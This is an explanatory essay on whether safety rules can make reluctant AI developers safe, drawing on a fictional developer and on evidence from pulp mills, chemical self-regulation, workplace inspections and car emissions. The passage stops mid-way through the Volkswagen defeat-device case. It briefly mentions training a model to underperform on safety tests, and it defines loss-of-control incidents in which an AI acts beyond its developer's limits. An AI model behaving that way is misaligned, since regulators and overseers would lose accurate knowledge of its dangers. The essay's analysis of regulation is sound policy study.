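# Whether regulation can produce safe AI from reluctant developers

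## What would it mean to make a reluctant AI developer safe?

AI safety regulation requires companies to look for dangers in the AI systems they build and to reduce them. This work was voluntary for years, but the European Union and several American states and cities now require some of it. Their laws cover some reluctant developers, meaning companies that would do less safety work if it were not required. People disagree about whether the extra work makes these companies' products safer or only makes the companies compliant.

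Larkfield, an imaginary company, has finished training a new model and wants to release it in three weeks. The law requires developers to test first whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Larkfield's managers think this risk is far-fetched, and a rival plans to release a similar model next month. An engineer prices two tests. In the cheaper one, the model answers 200 multiple-choice questions about microbiology over a weekend. In the more expensive one, engineers remove the model's trained refusals, and specialists then spend two months trying to get dangerous help from it. The law doesn't specify which kind of test is required. Larkfield runs the weekend test, the model passes, and the company releases it on time.

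Larkfield has broken no law. It has practiced minimal compliance, which means doing only what a rule literally requires. Whether the public is any safer depends on how well those 200 questions separate dangerous models from harmless ones. If they separated them very well, Larkfield's lack of enthusiasm would hardly matter.

### How mandated safety can fail

Larkfield could disobey by skipping the test, or by running it and reporting a false score. Every field of regulation has this problem, and regulators usually respond with inspections and penalties.

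The rule itself may be at fault. Suppose the statute requires the multiple-choice test, but the questions measure textbook knowledge while the danger lies in practical help with troubleshooting laboratory work. Larkfield and the most conscientious company in the industry could then both comply fully without making their models any safer. Heavier fines would not help, because both companies would already be following the rule.

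Or Larkfield could obey in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. It could test an early version of the model and release a later, more capable one, or train the model to do badly on the kind of question the test contains. The established term for this is "creative compliance". *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes firms working out how to "avoid the rule in substance whilst complying with its form". The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, is a standard example. *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (McBarnet, 2006) explains that a business can take a practice that might be criminal in one legal structure, repackage it in another and claim that it is lawful. The business then looks financially stronger to investors than it is. McBarnet argues that the prosecutions after Enron's fall did not directly address creative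 compliance.

All of these may look the same from outside, with a certificate on file and an unsafe model in use. One way to tell a badly aimed rule from creative compliance is to ask whether a willing company would have achieved anything under the same rule. If not, the rule is to blame. The two often reinforce each other, though. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites research on hospitals that had to publish some measures of patient safety and not others. Such hospitals may let the unpublished risks grow, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. The gap in the rule makes this evasion possible. A company may also respond to a rule with symbolic compliance, creating policies, offices or documents that signal obedience without changing what it does.

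### Kinds of rule, and what each demands of a regulator

Much depends on what kind of rule Larkfield faces. A performance rule sets a required result and leaves the method open. Car brakes, for example, must stop the car within a set distance, but the maker may build them however it likes. To write such a rule, a regulator must know what result to demand and be able to measure it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) treats measurement as the deciding condition. If a regulator can cheaply measure the harm, or something that closely follows it, a performance rule is workable and usually costs firms less than an order to install particular equipment. That advantage shrinks when measurement is very expensive or impossible.

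General-purpose AI models do not fit this pattern easily. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) say an AI-assisted braking system can readily be held to the same test as any other brake, since everyone agrees what a brake is for. A model that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts letters has no single task to test. The outputs that might worry a regulator are often too numerous to list, too hard to define or inaccessible to outsiders.

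A management rule requires a company to write and follow its own plan for managing risk. One example is the rule for American meat plants. Inspectors there used to rely on the sight and smell of carcasses, which do not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to chart its process, identify the points where contamination could be controlled, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the cause when a reading exceeded the limit. The plant chooses the limits and needs no advance approval, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

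A management rule suits a regulator who knows roughly what the goal is but cannot measure it well and cannot prescribe one method for very different firms. Coglianese and Crum think this describes AI, and they recommend management rules for it. The regulator still has to judge whether a company's plan is good and check whether the company follows it. Some management rules require only the plan. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that makes large users of toxic chemicals draw up plans for using less, and has a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but does not require the firms to carry the plans out.

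A disclosure rule makes a company publish or report information. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. The economists Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. But *Fudging the Nudge*, a later study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in how grading worked in practice.

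A regulator that requires disclosure must know what to measure and who will use the results. According to Weil and colleagues, people have to see the information, understand it and change their choices, and then the company has to notice and respond by reducing the risk. If any step fails, the disclosure produces paperwork without reducing the risk. Weil and colleagues advise governments to use another tool where experts have no agreed measure or where nobody can explain the risk clearly. A diner who sees a "B" hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere, but few of Larkfield's customers could do much with a table of test scores on biological weapons. The readers who matter would therefore be researchers, journalists, insurers and the regulator's own staff.

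### Why a developer may hold back

The most obvious reason for reluctance is that safety work uses specialists and computing power that could go into a better product. It also takes time, and Larkfield's two-month test would let its rival release first. Some developers also sincerely think the danger is small, so they see the work as a waste.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two situations that produce similar behaviour. In the first, the developer agrees with its critics about the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because it believes that a less careful competitor a year behind would do worse. It has limited resources for safety and wants to get as much safety from them as it can. In the second, the developer disagrees with its critics about the risks, or values commercial gains that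 they do not share, and it takes safety measures because someone is pressing it to.

According to Redwood Research, a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose the measures that satisfy whoever is pressing, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. Larkfield's weekend test, for example, is a good choice if the goal is to satisfy a statute.

Reluctance is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the law as much as on the company. A developer that would voluntarily spend a tenth of its computing power on safety is willing if the law requires a twentieth, but reluctant if it requires a third. The same company may also be eager to do one kind of work, such as guarding its trade secrets, but reluctant to do another.

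A company's employees and leadership may also disagree about safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. Employees at both companies feared that models not yet public were too unsafe to release. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the same story, reports that staff accuse management of putting the technology race above safety. These accounts show that a law can have supporters inside a company whose leadership resists it, though employees' beliefs do not settle how dangerous the models are. Redwood Research points out that staff are well placed to bargain for safety because they can threaten to leave, know which measures are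 worth asking for, and can see whether the company keeps its word.

### The work itself, and how much of it an outsider can see

Safety work on an AI model has several parts. Evaluations test what the model can do and how it tends to behave, including through attempts to provoke bad behaviour, called red-teaming. Safety training adjusts the model so that it refuses dangerous requests and acts as its developer intends. Safeguards are protections around the finished model, such as filters that block certain questions or answers. Security protects the model from theft, especially its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Monitoring means watching the model in use for misuse by customers and for loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to prevent it.

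Outsiders can see some parts of this work more easily than others. Anyone with an account can question a released model and learn something about its training and filters. Outsiders can also read what the company publishes, such as a summary of test results or a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. They cannot easily tell which tests the company ran but did not report, how well it guards the model's weights, or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

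Models used inside the company are even harder to see. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A law that requires testing only before public release would not cover those models.

Published documents are limited evidence of how a developer behaves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models. It gave Elon Musk's company xAI 50% on leadership commitment, quoting a statement that xAI "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". Scorers cannot learn from such a statement how anyone at the company behaves, so they may have trouble spotting safetywashing,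 the presentation of work as safety work when it does little for safety. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which may mean that their cultures are weak or only that they wrote little about the subject.

A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a company's claims, can cover more if the auditors are allowed inside the company. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that auditors examine a developer's risk assessments, emergency procedures and safety culture. It cites the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose teams review documents and procedures on site at nuclear facilities.

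### Three positions

Some people think compulsion is enough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told BBC radio in December 2024 that only government regulation can force the big companies to do more safety research, as Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* reported. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he doubted that companies would voluntarily set aside about a third of their computing resources for safety testing, but was not sure they would object if all of them had to: "It would be equally difficult for all of them." On this view, much of what looks like bad character is a response to competition. Larkfield skips the two-month test because its rival will skip it too, and a law that binds both companies removes that reason for skipping it.

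On this view, a brake works just as well if its maker resented fitting it. Compulsion may even teach companies about their own risks. Coglianese and Lazer note that companies often leave risks unstudied because the search costs more than they expect to gain from it. Once a law forces them to search, they sometimes find changes that benefit both the public and themselves. Supporters of the strictest regulation would let a regulator block a release until the developer produces convincing evidence of safety, and they expect that pressure to lead to better testing methods.

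Others hold that developers must want to be safe. *Safety culture for AI is important*, an essay summarising a research paper on the subject, argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people do not care about safety. Its examples are fraudulent companies that went through audits and carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. The essay accepts that audits and standards help when people inside an organisation already want to be safe.

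The deeper reason is that the people who build a model will usually be the first to notice something odd about it, often something no lawmaker thought to name. They must be free to pursue it and to halt the work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from technological disasters, compares this to the culture that lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one when safety demands it, and warns that no one can install such a culture like a component. Larkfield could write an excellent risk plan and still employ nobody who wanted to find a problem. Flexible rules make safety depend even more on the company's culture, because they leave more to its judgement. Black, writing about British financial regulation, concluded that rules built on broad principles work fully only if firms want to go beyond minimal compliance and they and the regulator already trust each other.

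The third position is that mandates do harm. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this through short fictional stories. In one, a safety researcher named Alice fears that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks have missed. The regulator is holding up the release because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice's manager, who has already allowed two months for the search for dangerous abilities, orders Alice to work only on the regulator's complaint or lose the job. The essay presents its stories as patterns, not forecasts, but it expects real cases of misdirected effort to be far more common than the dialogue suggests and only somewhat less obvious. Skilled safety researchers are few, and on this view every hour they spend complying with a poor rule is an hour taken from work they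 would have chosen for good reasons.

Mandates may also favour rich companies and make safety work harder. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns that a licensing scheme could weigh most heavily on developers with few resources, impede useful safety research and concentrate the market in a handful of rich firms. It raises many of the same concerns about registration, disclosure and auditing. A rule can also make it harder for a developer to find the fault the rule was meant to prevent. Coglianese and Crum, who favour regulation, give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and a developer that isn't allowed to handle data on race will find this harder to detect.

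## Is compelled safety work worse than voluntary safety work?

People who think safety depends on willing developers and people who expect mandates to do harm both tend to assume that a company does safety work better when it chooses to do it. If they are right, a law that forces Larkfield to run the two-month test will produce a worse test than a company that wanted the answer would have run. None of the main studies looked at AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from workplaces such as paper mills and chemical plants, where some companies do more than the law requires, others do as little as they can, and someone records pollution or injuries.

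### Why companies obey, and why some do more

Fear of penalties is the simplest motive. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) describes a traditional model in which businesses are "amoral calculators" that pay for compliance only when they expect the authorities to catch and punish them. Suppose the law did require Larkfield's two-month test, and the test cost $4 million. If the regulator catches one offender in five and fines it $10 million, breaking the law costs $2 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would skip the test. The regulator could change that by catching more than two offenders in five or raising the fine above $20 million.

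Many companies do more than the law requires. A company of this kind never would, because the extra work would cost money and avoid no fine. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), a study of trucking firms, names two other influences that earlier research had found. These are the risk of a bad reaction from people outside the company, such as neighbours or campaigners, and how strongly managers feel they ought to obey the law. Researchers call the outside pressure a "social license". In *Social license and environmental protection*, the term covers what society expects of a company "whether or not those expectations are embodied in law".

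These motives are hard to separate in practice. Managers at one pulp mill told Kagan and colleagues that they feared the public and the media more than any legal sanction, but they feared being caught violating the regulations, so the law still set the standard that the public enforced. One motive can also weaken another, since a small fine sometimes reduces people's sense of duty.

### Rules and managers at fourteen pulp mills

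Pulp mills turn wood into fibre for paper, and their waste water used to seriously damage rivers and bays. Kagan and colleagues studied 14 mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia. They interviewed managers at length and, for most mills, also spoke to regulators. They also collected figures from 1998 and 1999 on three water pollutants: organic matter, suspended solids, and chlorinated compounds that indicate the presence of dioxins.

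The researchers also sorted the mills by their managers' attitudes and actions, from "Environmental Laggards" through "Reluctant Compliers" and "Committed Compliers" to "Environmental Strategists" and "True Believers". They did this before analysing the pollution figures so that a mill's pollution record would not influence its label.

Regulation accounted for the largest improvements. Between 1990 and 1999, British Columbia's 22 pulp mills cut organic pollution per ton of pulp by 91% and chlorinated compounds by 83%. Across the industry, the biggest reductions came from costly equipment, such as wastewater treatment plants and machinery for bleaching pulp with chlorine dioxide instead of chlorine. Companies generally bought this equipment because a rule required it or because they expected one to. They often persuaded regulators to wait until a mill was due for rebuilding, but they eventually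 made the investment. Kagan and colleagues think it helped that every competitor could expect to make the same investment. Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar argument about safety testing at AI companies.

This decline also occurred at a reluctant mill. The researchers had records going back decades for two mills, and organic pollution fell steeply at both. One was among the cleanest in the sample, while the other was among the dirtiest and was the only mill they classed as a full Reluctant Complier.

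The law explained much less of the remaining differences between mills. All the mills generally complied with their permits, and the nine American and Canadian mills with comparable figures released on average only 38% of the organic pollution their permits allowed. Yet the three dirtiest mills in the sample released more than four times as much organic pollution as the three cleanest. American regulators had a reputation for strictness and frequent penalties, but American mills were no cleaner on average than the others. Mills within a single state differed as much as mills in different countries.

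That comparison makes the slower regulator look good because it covers only 1998. The United States required its mills to install a second stage of waste-water treatment in the 1970s, while British Columbia did not require this of its coastal mills until the 1990s. The Canadian mills therefore had newer and better equipment by 1998, but their waste water had been dirtier for about twenty years before they installed it.

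Managers' attitudes predicted pollution better than jurisdiction did. The table gives the averages that Kagan and colleagues report for organic pollution and accidental chemical spills.

| Type of management | Organic pollution (kg a day) | Chemical spills a year (seven US mills only) |
|---|---|---|
| True Believer | 1,288 | 0 |
| Environmental Strategist | 2,304 | 1.5 |
| Committed Complier | 3,607 | 3.5 |
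| Reluctant Complier | 4,726 | 3 |

The more committed managers tended to have better equipment. They also looked harder for changes that would cut both pollution and costs, and took more care from day to day. One environmental manager calculated that a year's environmental mistakes cost the mill $2.8 million, mostly in lost production and cleanup, not counting fines.

Outside pressure mattered too. The clean mill with the long record was visible from a city's downtown offices, and its environmental manager met local campaigners two or three times a month. The Reluctant Complier, in the same state and under the same laws, was the main employer in a small town miles from any city. But pressure did not always make managers more cooperative. When Greenpeace campaigned against a mill in New Zealand, the company went to court to restrain individual campaigners and ran its own publicity. That mill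 had the worst record in the sample for organic matter and suspended solids.

These findings are good evidence that willing managers ran cleaner mills, though the sample is too small to show how much of the difference their willingness caused. The bottom row of the table is a single mill, which used an older and dirtier process for part of its production that the researchers had to adjust for. Companies with higher profit margins in the early 1990s tended to have cleaner mills and more committed managers at the end of the decade, so commitment may partly reflect having money to spend. With only 14 mills, Kagan and colleagues could not run the statistical analysis that might have separated these causes. They also found no true laggards, and note that such companies are likely to turn researchers away.

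The study also does not show what willing managers would have done without the law, because the law had already made everyone buy the main equipment. One case suggests they would not have gone far ahead of their competitors. A Canadian mill spent $1 billion on new facilities and stopped using chlorine altogether in the early 1990s. Its paper was cream-coloured and cost more, demand was too low, and the mill went back to using some chlorine. Managers elsewhere considered the experiment a failure and did not copy it.

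Regulators noticed who was reluctant. When one state agency wanted both long-record mills to control dioxins, it gave the mill it trusted 18 months to submit one engineering report. It required the Reluctant Complier to file a preliminary report within six months, a plan for the agency's approval within eight, and the engineering report within ten.

### How symbols come to count as compliance

An agency can treat reluctant companies differently only if it can recognise them, and companies can look committed without being so. Kagan and colleagues judged managers by their decisions because a company can adopt a formal environmental management system for show. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career explaining how such symbolic compliance arises and how authorities come to accept it.

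Edelman's main case was American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers should comply. Employers needed a way to show good faith, so they created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. These were easy for outsiders to see, and they could leave hiring and promotion decisions largely unchanged. Personnel managers and lawyers then recommended them to other employers as the way to satisfy the law. Within a couple of decades, a large employer without such a policy looked negligent.

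A judge deciding whether an employer discriminated can see whether it has a policy and a grievance procedure more easily than how its managers make decisions. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and several colleagues analysed a sample of federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law governs help decide what counts as obeying it.

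Two Supreme Court decisions from 1998 allow an employer to defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and if the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. This gives employers more reason to have a procedure than to find out whether employees trust it. If employees stay silent because they expect retaliation, the procedure may protect the employer better than it protects them.

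Edelman did not think every such office was just for show. Some employers hire people who believe in the law's purpose and use their position to change things. The danger is that authorities who cannot tell the two kinds of office apart will reward both equally. Larkfield could appoint a safety committee that never delays a release. If the regulator accepted the committee's existence as proof of care, Larkfield's rivals would have good reason to appoint similar committees, and a company whose committee did stop releases would get no extra credit.

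Edelman's theory applies to voluntary programmes as well as compulsory ones, though people sometimes take it as an argument against compulsion. Voluntary programmes also reward companies for looking responsible, and often nobody has the power to check whether they are.

### Why volunteers can look safer than they are

Comparing a voluntary programme's members with other companies can be a badly misleading way to judge the programme, because companies that volunteer differ from the rest. Researchers call this the selection problem.

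The economist David Levine gave US lawmakers an example from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose Voluntary Protection Programs recognise workplaces with good safety management. OSHA reports that members have injury rates far below their industry averages. But a workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay, so members would look safe even if the programme did nothing.

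Changes in injury rates over time can also mislead. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, asked the lawmakers to imagine 100 firms with average injury rates that all adopt the programme's methods in the hope of joining, and to suppose that the methods have no effect. Two years later, by luck alone, some firms have fewer injuries and some have more. Only those with fewer injuries qualify. An analyst who studies the members will find that their injuries fell after they adopted the methods, and may credit the programme.

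Selection can also make a useful policy look useless. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, and someone who carelessly compared the two groups would conclude that inspections cause injuries. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because injury rates usually fall after a bad year even if nobody intervenes, so an inspection during the bad year can appear to have caused the improvement.

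It is often hard to tell whether self-selection makes a voluntary programme look better or worse than it is. Careful companies may join because they have to change little, and companies with a poor record may join because they need help or want a better reputation. A fair test has to compare members with non-members that were just as likely to improve without the programme.

### A voluntary programme without penalties

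Researchers have attempted this several times with Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans already had a poor opinion of chemical companies, and it got worse. The share with a favourable view fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

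The programme had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. Its code on preventing pollution called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a company could meet that requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

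Scholars disagreed about whether the programme could work. Many economists expected it to fail, because a dirty company could join to hide among clean ones, and any member could adopt the practices only on paper to save effort. King and Lenox call the result a smoke screen, because outsiders find it harder to tell which companies deserve pressure once all of them are members. Others thought the programme could change behaviour without formal penalties. In their view, chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers at meetings, engineers would share methods that worked, and new ideas about what a responsible company does would gradually take hold.

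King and Lenox's results, published in 2000, supported the sceptics. In one analysis, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, membership had no statistically significant effect. King and Lenox concluded that it is difficult for an industry to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger considered this work important but inconclusive. The first analysis did not correct for who chose to join. The second relied on the few plants whose membership status changed, and on a measure of output that companies reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose production fell by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

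Simply comparing Responsible Care participants with other companies can be misleading. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data for the 1990s, air pollution relative to plant size, weighted by toxicity, fell by an average of 11.8% a year for participants and 2.6% for other companies. But the two groups also differed in size, products, past pollution and much else. When the researchers compared similar plants and corrected for which companies had joined, the participants' advantage disappeared.

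The researchers' main correction used the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. If political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant there, meeting the programme's standards costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then also comes under the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. By looking at plants like the one in Louisiana, the researchers could estimate the effect of membership itself. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. They checked this with statistical tests, and also tried other predictors of joining, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began.

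The published version of the study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members' plants may still have become cleaner, but much more slowly than they would have without the programme.

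An increase of that size is surprising, and the estimate does not explain it. One possible explanation is the smoke screen, in which a company with a good reputation may face less pressure from campaigners and regulators. The exact figure depends on the data and method, and most of the analyses in an earlier draft showed no change. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution in these years than that it raised pollution by about a sixth.

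The industry later answered one of the main criticisms of Responsible Care by requiring third-party certification from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

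Results like these cannot rule out a modest benefit, which could be too small for the data to reveal. But certification could plausibly achieve little, because a certifier may check whether a company follows its management practices without checking how much it pollutes. Certifiers may also go easy on the companies that pay them, as an experiment with pollution auditors in India found.

Responsible Care is also an imperfect test of willingness because chemical companies had to adopt the programme to stay in their trade association. Some participants were therefore reluctant companies under a rule that nobody enforced. The studies are strong evidence against relying on promises without targets or penalties, but much weaker evidence about companies that do safety work because their managers believe in it.

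### Inspections that employers did not choose

In California, by contrast, employers could not volunteer. Between 1996 and 2006 the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, regardless of recent accidents. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces in the same industries and regions that the agency had not chosen.

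Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (likely range about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (likely range about 8% to 51%). The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections harmed sales, employment or credit ratings, and 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others.

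The researchers took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than from the injury logs that the law requires employers to keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. Relying on the logs could therefore make inspections look harmful. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for bad record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled.

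Levine told lawmakers that the study was like a clinical trial, but CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's research clearinghouse, rated its causal evidence as moderate. The inspecting agency had chosen workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know the full list it chose from, so they built a comparison group by matching. A few workplaces in that group may have been selected but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. CLEAR accepted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, and that the inspections were at least partly responsible for the difference afterwards.

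A later study of federal inspections avoided the problem, because the researchers knew which workplaces had been in the lottery. It covered 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the country. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* (Arnold Ventures) reports that, in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect of an inspection itself may be somewhat larger, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of those not chosen were inspected within three years anyway. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years,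 and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most.

These studies make it likely that inspections reduce injuries, perhaps by a few per cent or by about a tenth. Employers became safer even though they had no choice about being inspected, but the studies do not show that fear was the reason. As Levine notes, an inspector may make an employer fix a violation, but may also point out a danger it had missed or remind it to pay attention. A willing employer who did not know that a machine guard was faulty could benefit from an inspection just as it would from a consultant's visit. The researchers did not sort employers by attitude, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from reluctant ones.

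The 15.9% rise in pollution and the 9.4% fall in injuries concern different harms in different industries, so comparing them cannot show that compulsion works better. Members of Responsible Care still had to obey environmental law, so the chemical studies estimate what a weak voluntary programme added to regulation. The California study estimates what an inspection added to rules already in force. None of these studies compares the same safety work done by willing and unwilling companies, so they cannot show whether compulsion makes the work itself worse.

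### Keeping a promise while someone watches

Research on American air pollution comes closer, because it looks at voluntary promises and enforcement at the same facilities. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and correcting their own violations, and the study set out to find which of these improved their compliance and which had made only a symbolic gesture.

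Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Surveillance and threats both put pressure on a facility, but an explicit threat pushes it to make the promise, which it can do just by signing. Close surveillance means that inspectors are likely to find out how the facility behaves, whatever it has promised.

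Suppose Larkfield promises to run the two-month test before every release. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that Larkfield is more likely to keep the promise if it made it freely and inspectors regularly visit both Larkfield and its rivals, and less likely if it signed because the regulator had threatened it the week before.

Short and Toffel think that how regulators enforce the law can strengthen or undermine a company's own sense of obligation. That may be right, but the selection problem appears here too, because a company that comes forward before anyone threatens it may have been more committed from the start. If so, removing the threat would not make the others more committed. The finding also concerns promises to self-police, so it does not show that threats fail when a regulator uses them to enforce a definite rule.

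Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a company's good intentions but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. A regulator who accepts a promise from a company with a bad record should therefore expect to keep inspecting it.

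## How have other industries answered safety rules they resisted?

Inspectors who keep watching a reluctant company still have to decide what to check. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have faced safety rules for decades, and have often objected that new ones were too expensive or technically impossible. One hypothesis is that reluctant companies improve whatever someone measures under real conditions and neglect the rest. Three well-known cases about cars and one about an airliner support parts of it.

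### Catalytic converters

In 1970 the US Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which set a performance rule requiring carmakers to cut the main pollutants in new cars' exhaust by 90% within about five years. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to enforce it. According to EPA's *Milestones*, a new car could emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile from 1975, and no more than 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile from 1976.

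Nobody yet knew how to build such a car. Lawmakers were aware of this, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association for emission-control manufacturers. Economists call such a law "technology-forcing", and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) considers the 1970 Act probably the most famous American example. Carmakers had to invent the missing technology, whereas power plants could meet their limits with equipment already on sale, according to Tom Cackette, a former California regulator who spoke to the motoring publication Hagerty.

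American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester asked the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits (*Decision of the Administrator*, 1973). The EPA first refused, but a federal appeals court sent the case back, and in April 1973 the agency gave the industry an extra year. For 1975 it set weaker temporary limits, which were stricter in California than elsewhere. Congress then postponed the original limits again, so the hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and new cars did not have to meet the original figure until the mid-1990s.

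The companies were therefore partly right about the schedule, but wrong if they meant that nobody could meet the limits. Honda had already shown the EPA a small car that met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a catalytic converter.

Even the temporary limits changed what companies built. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that almost every carmaker first installed oxidation catalysts, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers later moved to three-way converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides. The industry typically opposed such rules because of their cost, which was significant. But car prices did not appear to rise by the full cost, and the rules had only a minor effect on total sales.

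Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that historians give the federal law too much credit, and that the technology would have developed more slowly if California had not insisted on tough standards in the early 1970s. If so, the industry's delays in Washington did less damage because California, a large market, did not wait for federal action.

The EPA estimates that new American cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Catalytic converters account for only part of that reduction, since later rules, better fuel and computer-controlled engines also contributed. The Live Science essay, reposted by e-mc2.gr, reports that Los Angeles air contained 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does today. Part of that drop came from converters, which require unleaded petrol because lead ruins the catalyst, and the rest came from separate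 limits on lead in petrol.

The law worked on an industry that had fought it, though it took about a decade for two of the pollutants and more than two decades for the third. The delays did less harm than they might have because the limits were numerical. Everyone could see how far the industry was from meeting them, and Congress had to vote openly to postpone the deadline.

### Volkswagen's two sets of behaviour

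By the mid-2000s, nitrogen oxides from diesel engines were one of the hardest remaining problems. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty* reports that Liang, an engineer who had worked in Volkswagen's diesel department, admitted in court that from about 2006 he and several colleagues were designing a diesel engine for the American market. When they realised that it could not meet the stricter US limits, they wrote software that recognised the official test.

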